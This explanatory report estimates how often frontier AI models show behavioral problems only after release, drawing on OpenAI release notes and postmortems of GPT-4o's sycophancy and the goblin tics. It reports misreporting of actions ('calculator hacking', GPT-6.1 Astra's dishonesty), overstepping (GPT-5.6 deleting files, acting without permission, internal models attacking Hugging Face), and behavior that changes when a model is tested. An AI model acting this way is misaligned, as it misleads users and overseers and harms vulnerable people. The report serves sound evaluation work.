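# How Often Frontier AI Models Show Serious Behavioral Problems Only After Release

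## What is being counted

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers test these models before launch, but some still turn out after release to flatter, insult or deceive people, refuse harmless requests or delete files. The base rate of such problems is the share of launches since November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, that were followed within a specified time by a specified kind of behavioral problem. A behavioral problem is recurring behavior that the developer did not intend or that breaks the developer's own stated rules.

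The rate matters for deciding how far to trust testing before release. Every released model has in some sense passed its developer's tests, since the developer saw the results and went ahead. The base rate is therefore roughly the chance that a model that passed will still show a problem in public. This differs from the share of faults that the tests miss. If one developer catches ninety faults before launch and misses ten, while another catches none and misses ten, their public records would look alike, though the first developer has far better tests.

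Testing before release will almost inevitably miss some problems. *PosteriorBench* (2026) points out that people use a deployed model more often, and with more varied inputs, than testers do, so a behavior too rare to appear in testing can still occur after release. In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including one. They also fault ordinary test suites for covering too few uses and relying on deliberately difficult prompts, and note that models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) makes the stronger claim that developers typically discover the full range of failures only after deployment.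 All three papers introduce methods for finding bad behavior more efficiently, so the researchers have some reason to stress the gap. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts with no such method to promote, describes the same "evaluation gap" between test results and real-world risk.

The rate also matters for copies of a model that never receive later fixes. A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model without the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a developer running a model on its own servers can monitor usage, limit how fast people use it, revoke access, update safeguards, and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded or stolen. OpenAI's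 *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two models with downloadable weights, acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain them to bypass refusals and that OpenAI could then neither add mitigations nor revoke access. How quickly a developer fixes its own version makes no difference to people exposed to such a copy.

### Where a model's behavior can change

Training starts with pre-training, in which a model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data. Post-training then shapes how the resulting base model responds to people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a postmortem (a developer's published account of what went wrong, why it was missed and what changed), describes how the company does this. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning,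 the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and how much each one counts shapes the model's behavior.

OpenAI then tests the model. As of that May 2025 account, testing consisted of standard evaluation datasets, hands-on sessions by experienced staff (which OpenAI calls "vibe checks"), safety evaluations, and a trial with a small number of users. For potentially frontier models, OpenAI added red teaming, in which people deliberately attack the model to find its weaknesses. The process continues after launch. In the year after it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model under the same name, each with new post-training.

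Retraining a model changes its weights and takes time. A developer can change a model's behavior faster by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that it places before every conversation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on January 22, 2026, the company edited the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational. Developers can also add or tighten filters, which are separate programs that block harmful inputs or outputs. The system prompt and filters are part of the product layer, which consists of the software, settings and instructions around a model's trained weights. This layer also includes memory, web access, other tools and limits on conversation length.

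What people call a model is usually a model plus a product layer, and this combination can change while its name stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehavior varied more within the life of one GPT-5-series model than between that model and its neighbor. They caution that system-prompt updates and other changes during deployment complicate the comparison. A download contains only the weights, so if the developer fixed a fault with a new system prompt, the fault is still in the weights, and whoever runs a copy has to notice it and fix it themselves.

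### The denominator

The denominator is the number of model launches between November 2022 and November 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta (Llama). A launch is the first time the public can use a newly named model, either in an app or through a programming interface for other software. For each launch, the report counts only the most capable general-purpose model that the developer offered the public.

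Developers' own lists need some sorting before they yield such a number. The same release notes list the rollout of GPT-5.6 Sol, on July 9, 2026, next to an August revision of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Only the rollout is a launch. Developers also now sell whole families of models, with names such as GPT-6.1 Terra, which appears in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* for October 26, 2026. Models in a family often share much of their training, so counting every one could record the same fault three or four times. The count therefore includes only the most capable model at each launch.

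Snapshot updates have their own denominator, separate from launches. A snapshot update is a changed version of a model that is already public, served under the same name, like the five for GPT-4o. Counting these updates as launches would distort both the rate and the timing. For example, a fault introduced by GPT-4o's April 2025 update appeared within days of the update, but eleven months after the model's launch. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, makes a similar distinction. According to the California Legislature's analysis, developers must publish a transparency report before deploying either a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That would be a clearer rule than "most capable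 on offer", but developers often don't publish the figures, whereas anyone can see which models they sell.

Chinese developers are a separate group for two reasons. First, their leading models mostly circulate as downloadable weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) names DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 among the leading downloadable models in August 2025. Many companies can host such a model, each with its own system prompt and filters, so there may be no single product to watch or party to fix it. Second, the English-language press and incident databases (public collections of reported harms or near-harms involving AI) probably cover these models less thoroughly, so a clean record would be weak evidence of good behavior. Meta also published the weights of its Llama models, but it stays with the other four because it ran Llama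 in its own assistant, where it could apply fixes and ordinary users could complain.

Small models are also counted separately, because they generally attract fewer users and less scrutiny. Adding dozens of them to the denominator would lower the rate but provide little information about the flagship models.

### The numerator

The numerator is the number of those launches after which a behavioral problem came to light or needed correcting. A problem counts whether its cause is in the weights or in the product layer, because a user who is insulted can't tell which is responsible. Serious problems are those rated 2 or 3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

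The count excludes complaints about outages, price, missing abilities and ordinary factual errors. A model that gives no answer during an outage has not misbehaved. A model that gets a date wrong shows a limit of ability, whereas acting as if it had run a search when it had not is a behavior. The boundary is blurry, and a sudden jump in errors after an update can fall on either side.

The last exclusion is jailbreaks that need a determined adversary. A jailbreak is a prompt built to get a model past its rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that such attacks have become harder but that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps. If every successful attack counted, nearly every launch would qualify and the rate would carry no information. A behavior that ordinary users stumble on does count, even if someone else could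 also have provoked it deliberately. (People who goad a chatbot for sport fall somewhere in between, and those cases need individual judgment.)

The count also excludes problems in models that the public could not yet use. For example, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI models in internal testing attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

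### What the developer knew beforehand

"Only after release" can mean several things, depending on what the developer knew at launch. The strictest definition counts only problems that were unknown before release, including those that could have been found. One example is what Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking", in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had performed a search. The researchers later simulated that launch using conversations from an earlier model, and they concluded that an automated audit would have surfaced the behavior in time.

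A looser count also includes problems that some testers noticed but the developer did not act on. One example is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Expert testers had remarked that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update, then rolled it back within days.

The loosest reading also counts problems that the developer disclosed in advance but underestimated. Calculator hacking is close to an example of this too. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI knew of the behavior, and Williams and colleagues predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. The example is inexact because the prediction was a research forecast, not a warning to users at launch. The grade therefore applies to a problem in a particular model, since the same behavior can be a surprise in one release and underestimated in a later one.

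The base rate depends heavily on which problems count, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a developer launches ten models in four years, and serious problems appear after five of the launches. In two of the five cases, nobody at the company had suspected the problem. In a third, a tester had written in an internal channel that the model picked fights with people, and the launch went ahead. In the other two, the developer had warned in its launch documents that the model deleted files without asking in about one coding session in 1,000, but users found that it did so in one in 50. The base rate is 20% if only unknown problems count, 30% if the problem the tester reported also counts, and 50% if the two underestimated problems count as well. If the tester's message never leaked, an outsider would count that problem as unknown and calculate the strictest rate as 30% instead of 20%.

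That last step is a weakness of any count from public records, because "unknown before release" usually means only that no evidence of earlier knowledge has become public. The strict figure therefore probably includes some problems that somebody inside the company had seen. The grades also point to different remedies. Unknown problems suggest that tests need wider coverage, whereas ignored warnings are a failure of the decision to launch, which better tests would have done little to prevent.

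### Deployment corrections

Much of the vocabulary for repairs after release goes back to *Deployment corrections*, a 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They adapted cybersecurity incident response to cases where an AI developer's testing falls short. In their account, danger after release arises mainly because testing missed something or because the deployed model has since become more capable, through new tools, new techniques or incremental updates that nobody tested separately.

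They sort the possible corrections into five categories: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its capabilities or features, restricting what people may use it for, and shutting it down. The process has four stages. First, the developer prepares by modeling threats and deciding in advance what would trigger a response and who can order it. Second, it monitors the deployed model. Third, when something goes wrong, it carries out the correction by stopping the harm from spreading and repairing the cause. Fourth, it retests the model before returning it to use and reviews why earlier checks missed the fault.

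O'Brien and colleagues wrote about catastrophes on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the political order. The problems counted here are far milder, so the usual fixes are different. A behavioral fix is any change that is meant to correct a behavioral problem: retraining, a new system prompt, a filter, a withdrawn feature, or a rollback, which replaces the released version with the earlier one. The 2023 categories cover most of these fixes, with one obvious omission.

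| Where the fix goes | Typical behavioral fix | Nearest entry in the 2023 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retraining | Removal of dangerous capabilities by further training |
| Weights | Rollback | Full market removal of the current model |
| System prompt | Rewritten or restored instructions | None |
| Filters | Blocking certain outputs | Output filtering |
| Other product layer | Shorter conversations, fewer tools, a withdrawn feature | Session resets, limits on tool use |

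The missing entry is the repair that OpenAI reached for first with GPT-4o, before the rollback.

The framework works only while the developer controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues say that their restrictions are largely unenforceable for models with openly available weights, and that theft would also remove control. They also doubt that developers will always use the control they have. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, but few other products depended on either by then. (Neither is in the denominator, because Tay dates from 2016 and Galactica was built for scientific text.) A company whose customers have built on a model stands to lose reputation and revenue by withdrawing it, possibly to a less careful competitor. Some problems will therefore have gone unfixed, and a count based only on fixes would miss them.

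## What release notes and changelogs record

Release notes are a developer's dated list of changes to its products. They are the obvious place to start counting behavioral fixes because the developer knows what it changed and when. But the developer also chooses which changes to mention, which greatly affects the count.

OpenAI keeps several lists of changes. Its *Model Release Notes* begin in July 2024 and deal almost entirely with models. The *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) cover the whole app, so they can list a new flagship model alongside sticker packs and a new payment method in Vietnam. The *Changelog* (2026) is for developers who build on the models through OpenAI's application programming interface (API).

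### OpenAI's model notes, entry by entry

OpenAI's model notes have 47 entries from July 18, 2024 to August 18, 2026. Releasebot, a service that collects software companies' release notes, keeps a copy titled *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which has ten later entries, up to November 24, 2026. Two of those ten, dated one day apart, announce the launch of GPT-6.2, apparently because OpenAI rewrote the entry and changed its date. Counting that pair once gives a total of 56 entries.

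| Kind of entry | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Launch or wider release of a model or feature | 27 | GPT-4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Neutral improvement | 8 | Most GPT-4o updates |
| Correction of style | 4 | Less teaser phrasing in GPT-5.3 Instant |
| Correction of behavior | 4 | Extended thinking time restored in GPT-5.2 |
| Rollback | 2 | GPT-4o (April 2025), o4-mini (June 2025) |
| Retirement of old models | 6 | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 |
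| Revision of the Model Spec | 5 | Principles for teenage users |
| Total | 56 | |

Most of the 27 entries in the top row don't count as launches for the base rate. They include coding variants, small models, features such as scheduled tasks, and models that were already available to programmers, such as GPT-4.1. The Model Spec entries record changes to OpenAI's rules rather than to any model, though some of these changes were probably responses to problems. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI extended its guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania.

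The middle rows depend on judgment. A neutral improvement mainly promises better quality or newer knowledge. A correction of style mainly changes tone, length or phrasing, and a correction of behavior changes what the model does. By this sorting, OpenAI announced 18 changes to models that were already public, and ten were corrections or rollbacks.

Other people would sort some entries differently. OpenAI listed more frequent emojis among GPT-4o's improvements in January 2025, then listed fewer emojis as an improvement in March. Both updates count as neutral here because they were mostly about ability, but the March update partly undid the January one. Similarly, a system-prompt edit in January 2026 made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and 19 days later OpenAI made its tone "more measured and grounded". The later change looks like a correction of an earlier correction, although OpenAI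 did not describe it as one.

OpenAI plainly stated a fault for only six of the ten corrections: excessive agreeableness in GPT-4o, a rise in content flags for o4-mini, the accidental cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time, teaser phrases in GPT-5.3 Instant, overlong and bullet-heavy answers in GPT-5.5 Instant, and flattery in GPT-6. A strict count would therefore be six. A generous count would be twelve, because it would also include the other four corrections, the March 2025 emoji change, and the launch of GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI presented largely as a fix for its predecessor's manner.

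The notes also allow a rough estimate of how often snapshot updates are rolled back. Thirteen entries announce a changed version of a public model under its existing name. OpenAI rolled back one of these updates (about 8%), the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Including the o4-mini rollback raises the rate to two in fourteen, or 14%, but that figure is probably too high. The notes mention the o4-mini update only because it failed, and they omit unannounced updates that went well.

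### The corrections themselves

On June 6, 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after releasing it. The new version was meant to improve response length, but OpenAI's automated monitoring detected an increase in "content flags", presumably automatic marks on material that may break its content rules. OpenAI did not say which rules, or how large the increase was. The model may have produced more harmful material, but longer answers would also have given the monitoring more text to flag.

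OpenAI's own monitoring prompted the rollback, not widespread user complaints. OpenAI had never announced the update, so there would probably be no public record of it if the flags had stayed level. About a month earlier, in its postmortem on GPT-4o, the company had admitted that its release notes lacked detail and promised to announce even subtle model updates. Because o4-mini is a small model, the case belongs with the snapshot updates and does not affect the rate for flagship launches.

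The GPT-5.2 error was a matter of settings. A reasoning model works through a problem at some length before it answers, and since September 2025 paying ChatGPT users have been able to choose how long it spends. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It unintentionally shortened the Extended setting as well. It restored Extended on February 4, after 25 days, and the model notes have no entry about the January change before that date. (On February 3, it had deliberately trimmed Standard a little further.)

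During those 25 days, people who chose Extended for a hard question got less reasoning than the setting had previously given them. OpenAI gave no measure of how much worse the answers were, if they were worse at all. The case fits the definition of a behavioral problem only loosely, since it could also be called a loss of ability. It counts here because OpenAI did not intend it and it changed how the model handled every such question. Testing before launch could not have caught the error, because OpenAI introduced it 30 days after GPT-5.2 came out.

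OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3, 2026, partly in response to complaints about ChatGPT's tone. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* reports that users had complained that ChatGPT was preachy and treated them as if they were panicking when they only wanted information. Some had canceled their subscriptions. The new model was meant to use lines such as "take a breath" less often. OpenAI said that problems of tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks".

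Thirteen days later, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, a model intended to fix ChatGPT's manner, to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". The habit may have been new or carried over from GPT-5.2. The problem was minor, but ordinary users could hardly have missed it, and the dates of the release and the update are unusually clear.

Flattery has been more persistent. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o for it in April 2025, and on October 29, 2026, according to Releasebot's copy of the notes, the company updated GPT-6 to "reduce overly flattering language". The change applied to Free, Go and signed-out users. On the Plus and Pro plans, it applied only to the model that takes over once a user reaches the GPT-6 message limit. The OpenAI app notes show that Free and Go users were due to start getting GPT-6 three weeks earlier, on October 8, in a version named Luna. Luna is one of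 the cheaper models in the GPT-6 family, so a count limited to flagships would leave this case out, even though it affected every ChatGPT user below the Plus plan.

The remaining corrections vary in importance. In May 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt so that the model would call the image tool when a user wanted an image. In October 2025, it retrained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. That correction was much more important than those for bullet points or teasers, but a simple tally counts them equally.

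When OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's voice mode in June 2025, it warned in its release notes that the new version might sometimes vary unexpectedly in tone and pitch, and that it would still, on rare occasions, produce sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music. Making such sounds is certainly misbehavior, but because OpenAI disclosed it at release, it would count as a problem discovered afterward only if it turned out to be more common than the warning suggested.

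### What is missing

Some entries contain almost no information. OpenAI jokingly described an August 12, 2024 update to GPT-4o as "Bug fixes and performance improvements". It said it would like to explain exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and describing such changes in detail was still a research problem. A November 2024 entry on GPT-4o mini is a single sentence listing which users would get the update.

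More detailed entries do not always reveal behavioral problems. In its April 25, 2025 entry, OpenAI said it had made subtle changes to how GPT-4o responded, making the model "more proactive" and better at guiding conversations. Four days later, it reverted the update because the model had become sycophantic. The label "neutral improvement" therefore reflects how OpenAI described an update and is weak evidence of how the model behaved.

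The model notes have no launch entry for o1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 Instant or GPT-6 Astra. The OpenAI app notes have dated entries for all of these except o1, and 9to5Mac includes GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in its history of the releases leading up to GPT-6 Astra. The model notes do have three entries about changes to GPT-5.2. A rate calculated from the model notes alone would be too high, because it would include fixes to models whose launches weren't counted.

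Between the June 2026 and August 2026 versions of the page, OpenAI removed a stray comma from the o4-mini entry but added none of the missing launches. The page also starts nearly twenty months after ChatGPT came out, so it omits the launches of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The model notes and the app notes also lack entries on two known problems, the habit some models developed of bringing up goblins and GPT-5.6's deletion of users' files. Both problems became public in other ways. OpenAI now publishes combined notes for all its products. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) for October 23 to 27 and a partly Filipino edition, OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), for November 10 to 13 have ten entries between them, on subjects including workspace analytics and a digital wallet. None of the ten is a behavioral fix.

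OpenAI's API changelog has a label for fixes. From July to November 2026, OpenAI used it once, on September 25, for an image-encoding bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. OpenAI fixed the bug three days after launching the two models. This report does not count the case because the bug affected the models' ability rather than their behavior.

OpenAI's changelog also records four updates between late June and late November 2026 to "chat-latest", a model programmers can use that follows whichever model ChatGPT is currently using. The entries repeat nearly the same stock paragraph and don't describe what changed in the model's behavior. Three of the updates have the same dates as entries in the app notes, which give some description. Releasebot's copy of the model notes has no matching entry for the fourth, on November 24.

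Inconsistent dates are a smaller problem. OpenAI gave June 27, 2026 as GPT-4.5's retirement date in one set of notes and June 26 in another. GPT-6 Astra's release is harder to date because the API changelog lists it as released on September 3, while the app notes from the same day described access for "a limited set of organizations", with wider availability to follow in the coming days. Errors of this size may invalidate a measured delay of two or three days, but not one of several weeks.

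### Other developers disclose different things

A count like the one above would be hard to repeat for OpenAI's competitors, because they publish different kinds of record.

Anthropic has published dated system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, in addition to ordinary release notes. Readers can compare two versions to see which instructions Anthropic added or removed, even if it never announced the change. In the prompt for Claude Opus 4, launched in May 2025, Anthropic told the model not to begin an answer by praising the question. This suggests that Anthropic had seen the tendency and was suppressing it in the apps. Programmers who used the same model through the API did not get that prompt. Readers also cannot learn about retraining from the published prompts, which seldom include the reason for an instruction.

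xAI put Grok's system prompts in a public code repository in May 2025, after an unauthorized edit to a prompt had made Grok raise a political topic in unrelated conversations. A repository keeps every past version, so outsiders can date a change closely and see the exact words that xAI removed. It is reliable only as long as xAI keeps it in step with the live product.

Google's notes for the Gemini app have mostly announced features and new models, and Google has not routinely published the app's prompts. Google could easily fix a behavioral problem in Gemini without leaving an official record. If a count found few corrections for Gemini and ten for OpenAI, the most likely explanation would be a difference in what the two companies record.

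### Why a fuller changelog makes a developer look worse

Suppose two developers each make ten behavioral fixes in a year. One describes eight of them in its release notes. The other describes two and lists the rest as "improvements" or omits them. Anyone counting from the notes would conclude that the first developer's models had gone wrong four times as often. If regulators or customers used such counts to rank companies, the first developer would rank worse because of its candor and would have a good reason to describe fewer fixes.

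None of the first 15 entries in OpenAI's model notes, from July 2024 to April 25, 2025, is a correction, compared with ten of the next 41. The models may have developed more faults, or OpenAI may have become quicker to fix them. But the increase begins with the GPT-4o rollback, after which OpenAI promised to say more about its updates, so at least part of it is probably due to better disclosure. The increase therefore doesn't by itself show that OpenAI's models got worse.

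The same effect appears when one compares OpenAI's lists with each other. The OpenAI app notes, as of October 30, 2026, include seven of the ten corrections found in the model notes. They lack the o4-mini rollback, the image-tool fix and the GPT-6 flattery fix. They also include at least three corrections that the model notes lack:

- On August 15, 2025, eight days after launching GPT-5, OpenAI made its default personality warmer because users had found it too reserved. It said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.
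- On January 20, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that sometimes made ChatGPT's voice mode repeat a user's custom instructions back to them.
- On June 24, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant so that it would adapt when a user pushed back on an answer, where it had tended to repeat its original approach.

Including the second list therefore raises the number of corrections from ten to at least thirteen, although the models behaved no differently. A correction in the notes is good evidence that something needed correcting, since OpenAI has little reason to invent one. A missing entry is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong, and it is hardly evidence when a developer's notes are sparse.

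## Postmortems of problems that came from training

In release notes, developers report that they changed something but rarely explain how the fault got past their tests. Postmortems are the best public source for that explanation. Two of OpenAI's most detailed postmortems cover faults that came from training. One is about GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, and the other is about repeated mentions of goblins in answers from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

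### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, 2025 and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt as a quick patch. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The faulty version was in use for about five days at most.

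When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). This New York Times investigation was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In a more serious case, *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports, citing Bloomberg, that a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI itself said that the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

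A week later, OpenAI thought a combination of changes had caused the sycophancy. The update included new ways of using user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to click thumbs-up on answers they like, and many people like being agreed with. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It didn't say what the primary signal was. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

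Hill and Valentino-DeVries give much the same explanation, that OpenAI put too much weight on the exchanges users liked. OpenAI's shorter account from April 29, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to teach its models, but the May 2 postmortem called that signal an addition. OpenAI may have used the same data in a different way before, but neither account explains the difference.

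### How a reward can produce flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics of this kind of failure. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreeing with a user's false belief. In the standard setup, training looks for the model that earns the most reward, minus a penalty for straying too far from the model it started with. The ideal solution has a simple form:

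π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y))

Here π_base is the starting model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, r is the reward for that response, and β measures how hard training pushes toward high rewards. Training multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. Training therefore amplifies a bias that comes from the reward, and sycophancy increases exactly when agreeing responses have a larger factor on average than other responses.

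In an invented example of a weakened signal, a model flatters in one reply out of five, so the odds of flattery are 1 to 4. The existing reward scores every flattering reply one point below every honest one. If β is 1, training on this reward divides the odds by e, about 2.7, and flattery falls to 8% of replies. Now the developer adds a second reward that scores flattering replies two points above honest ones, and averages the two. Flattering replies then score half a point higher overall, and the same training raises flattery from 20% to 29%. The old reward is still in place and still scores honest replies one point higher, but it counts for half as much.

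Shapira and colleagues also show that strong optimization can raise sycophancy even if honest replies score better on average, because a few flattering replies can have extremely high scores. In their computational experiments, rewards that favored agreement were common and caused behavior to drift in every configuration they considered. These results make OpenAI's explanation believable but don't confirm it, since the researchers didn't test GPT-4o's rewards. Their account of how a reward becomes biased also assumes that labelers compare pairs of responses, while a thumbs-up rates a single response and comes only from users who choose to click.

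### What the update passed

OpenAI's results on its standard evaluation datasets, including those on behavior, "generally looked good", but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. The company had research projects on related issues, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made them part of the release process. This gap is hard to excuse as a failure to anticipate the problem, because OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

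The A/B test, a trial with a small number of users, also went well. Employees called the winning candidate "HH", and four of them told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. This test probably could not have caught the fault, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will probably earn them in a trial too, whether it has become more useful or merely more flattering.

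OpenAI's safety evaluations focused mostly on malicious users trying to get a model to do direct harm. OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. A model that tells an ordinary person that a bad idea is brilliant could pass all these tests. OpenAI had some tests for deception and made-up facts, but it used them more to track progress than to block a release. An update it expected to be "fairly subtle" may well have had no red teaming.

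Expert testers had found the model slightly off, but according to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The article places this before the release decision. If that order is right, someone at OpenAI had already identified sycophancy as a problem when the company decided to release the model.

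OpenAI released the update because the trial users had liked it, and afterward called this "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the experts. He was clearly right in hindsight, but it is less clear what rule OpenAI should have followed, because the postmortem gives no figure for how often testers feel an update is slightly off and it turns out fine. If that happens with most updates, a developer that always listened to its testers would release very little.

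### What the rollback left in place

The quick patch on Sunday night changed the wording of GPT-4o's system prompt. Goldman's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* describes two versions that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted. The earlier one told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the later one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If the earlier prompt is genuine, it could have made the problem worse, though OpenAI's postmortem doesn't mention it as a cause.

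The version OpenAI then restored was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, called "GG", dated from late March, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. GG was one of those updates, but OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in math, science and coding. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 as the default model.

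OpenAI found the worst version of the problem, in HH, within days, but a milder one had been public for about a month. Altman had been receiving strange emails since March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to the hospital and three died. The reporting describes harm throughout the spring and summer of 2025, so the five days of HH can't account for all of it. The reporting also doesn't establish how many of these crises flattery caused.

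OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let volunteers try some models early, and to treat personality and other behavior as possible grounds for blocking a launch. There is some evidence that it kept the last promise. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal story, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI canceled the model's release, which was planned for October. The model was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Sycophancy still returned in the version of GPT-6 that OpenAI corrected in October 2026.

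### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much more trivial fault. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so staff looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked them to check for "goblin" and "gremlin" too. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't give the underlying frequency, so both words may still have been rare. It did not find the increase especially alarming.

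With GPT-5.4, a few months later, staff and users noticed many more mentions of goblins. This time OpenAI looked into their source and found that most came from conversations in which the user had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities on offer. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

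The Nerdy system prompt explained some of this, since it asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor. But it was not the whole cause. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had also used a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward gave the creature versions higher scores. No one had set out to reward goblins. The reward was for playfulness, and a goblin apparently counted as playful. (The 76.2% gives only the direction of the preference, so the advantage in each dataset could have been small.)

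This still didn't explain the other third of the mentions, because OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt. But when staff tracked the words during training, they found that mentions without the prompt had risen by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. The habit the model learned under the Nerdy prompt had spread to its other responses.

The habit also spread through the training data. OpenAI uses some of a model's own outputs as example answers in supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training. Once the reward had made mentions of goblins more common, more of them appeared in those outputs, and training on them made a model more likely to mention goblins without any further reward. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon"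 as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned them even more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had a Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex never to talk about goblins, gremlins and several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The habit remained in the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that removed the instruction for Codex users who wanted the mentions back.

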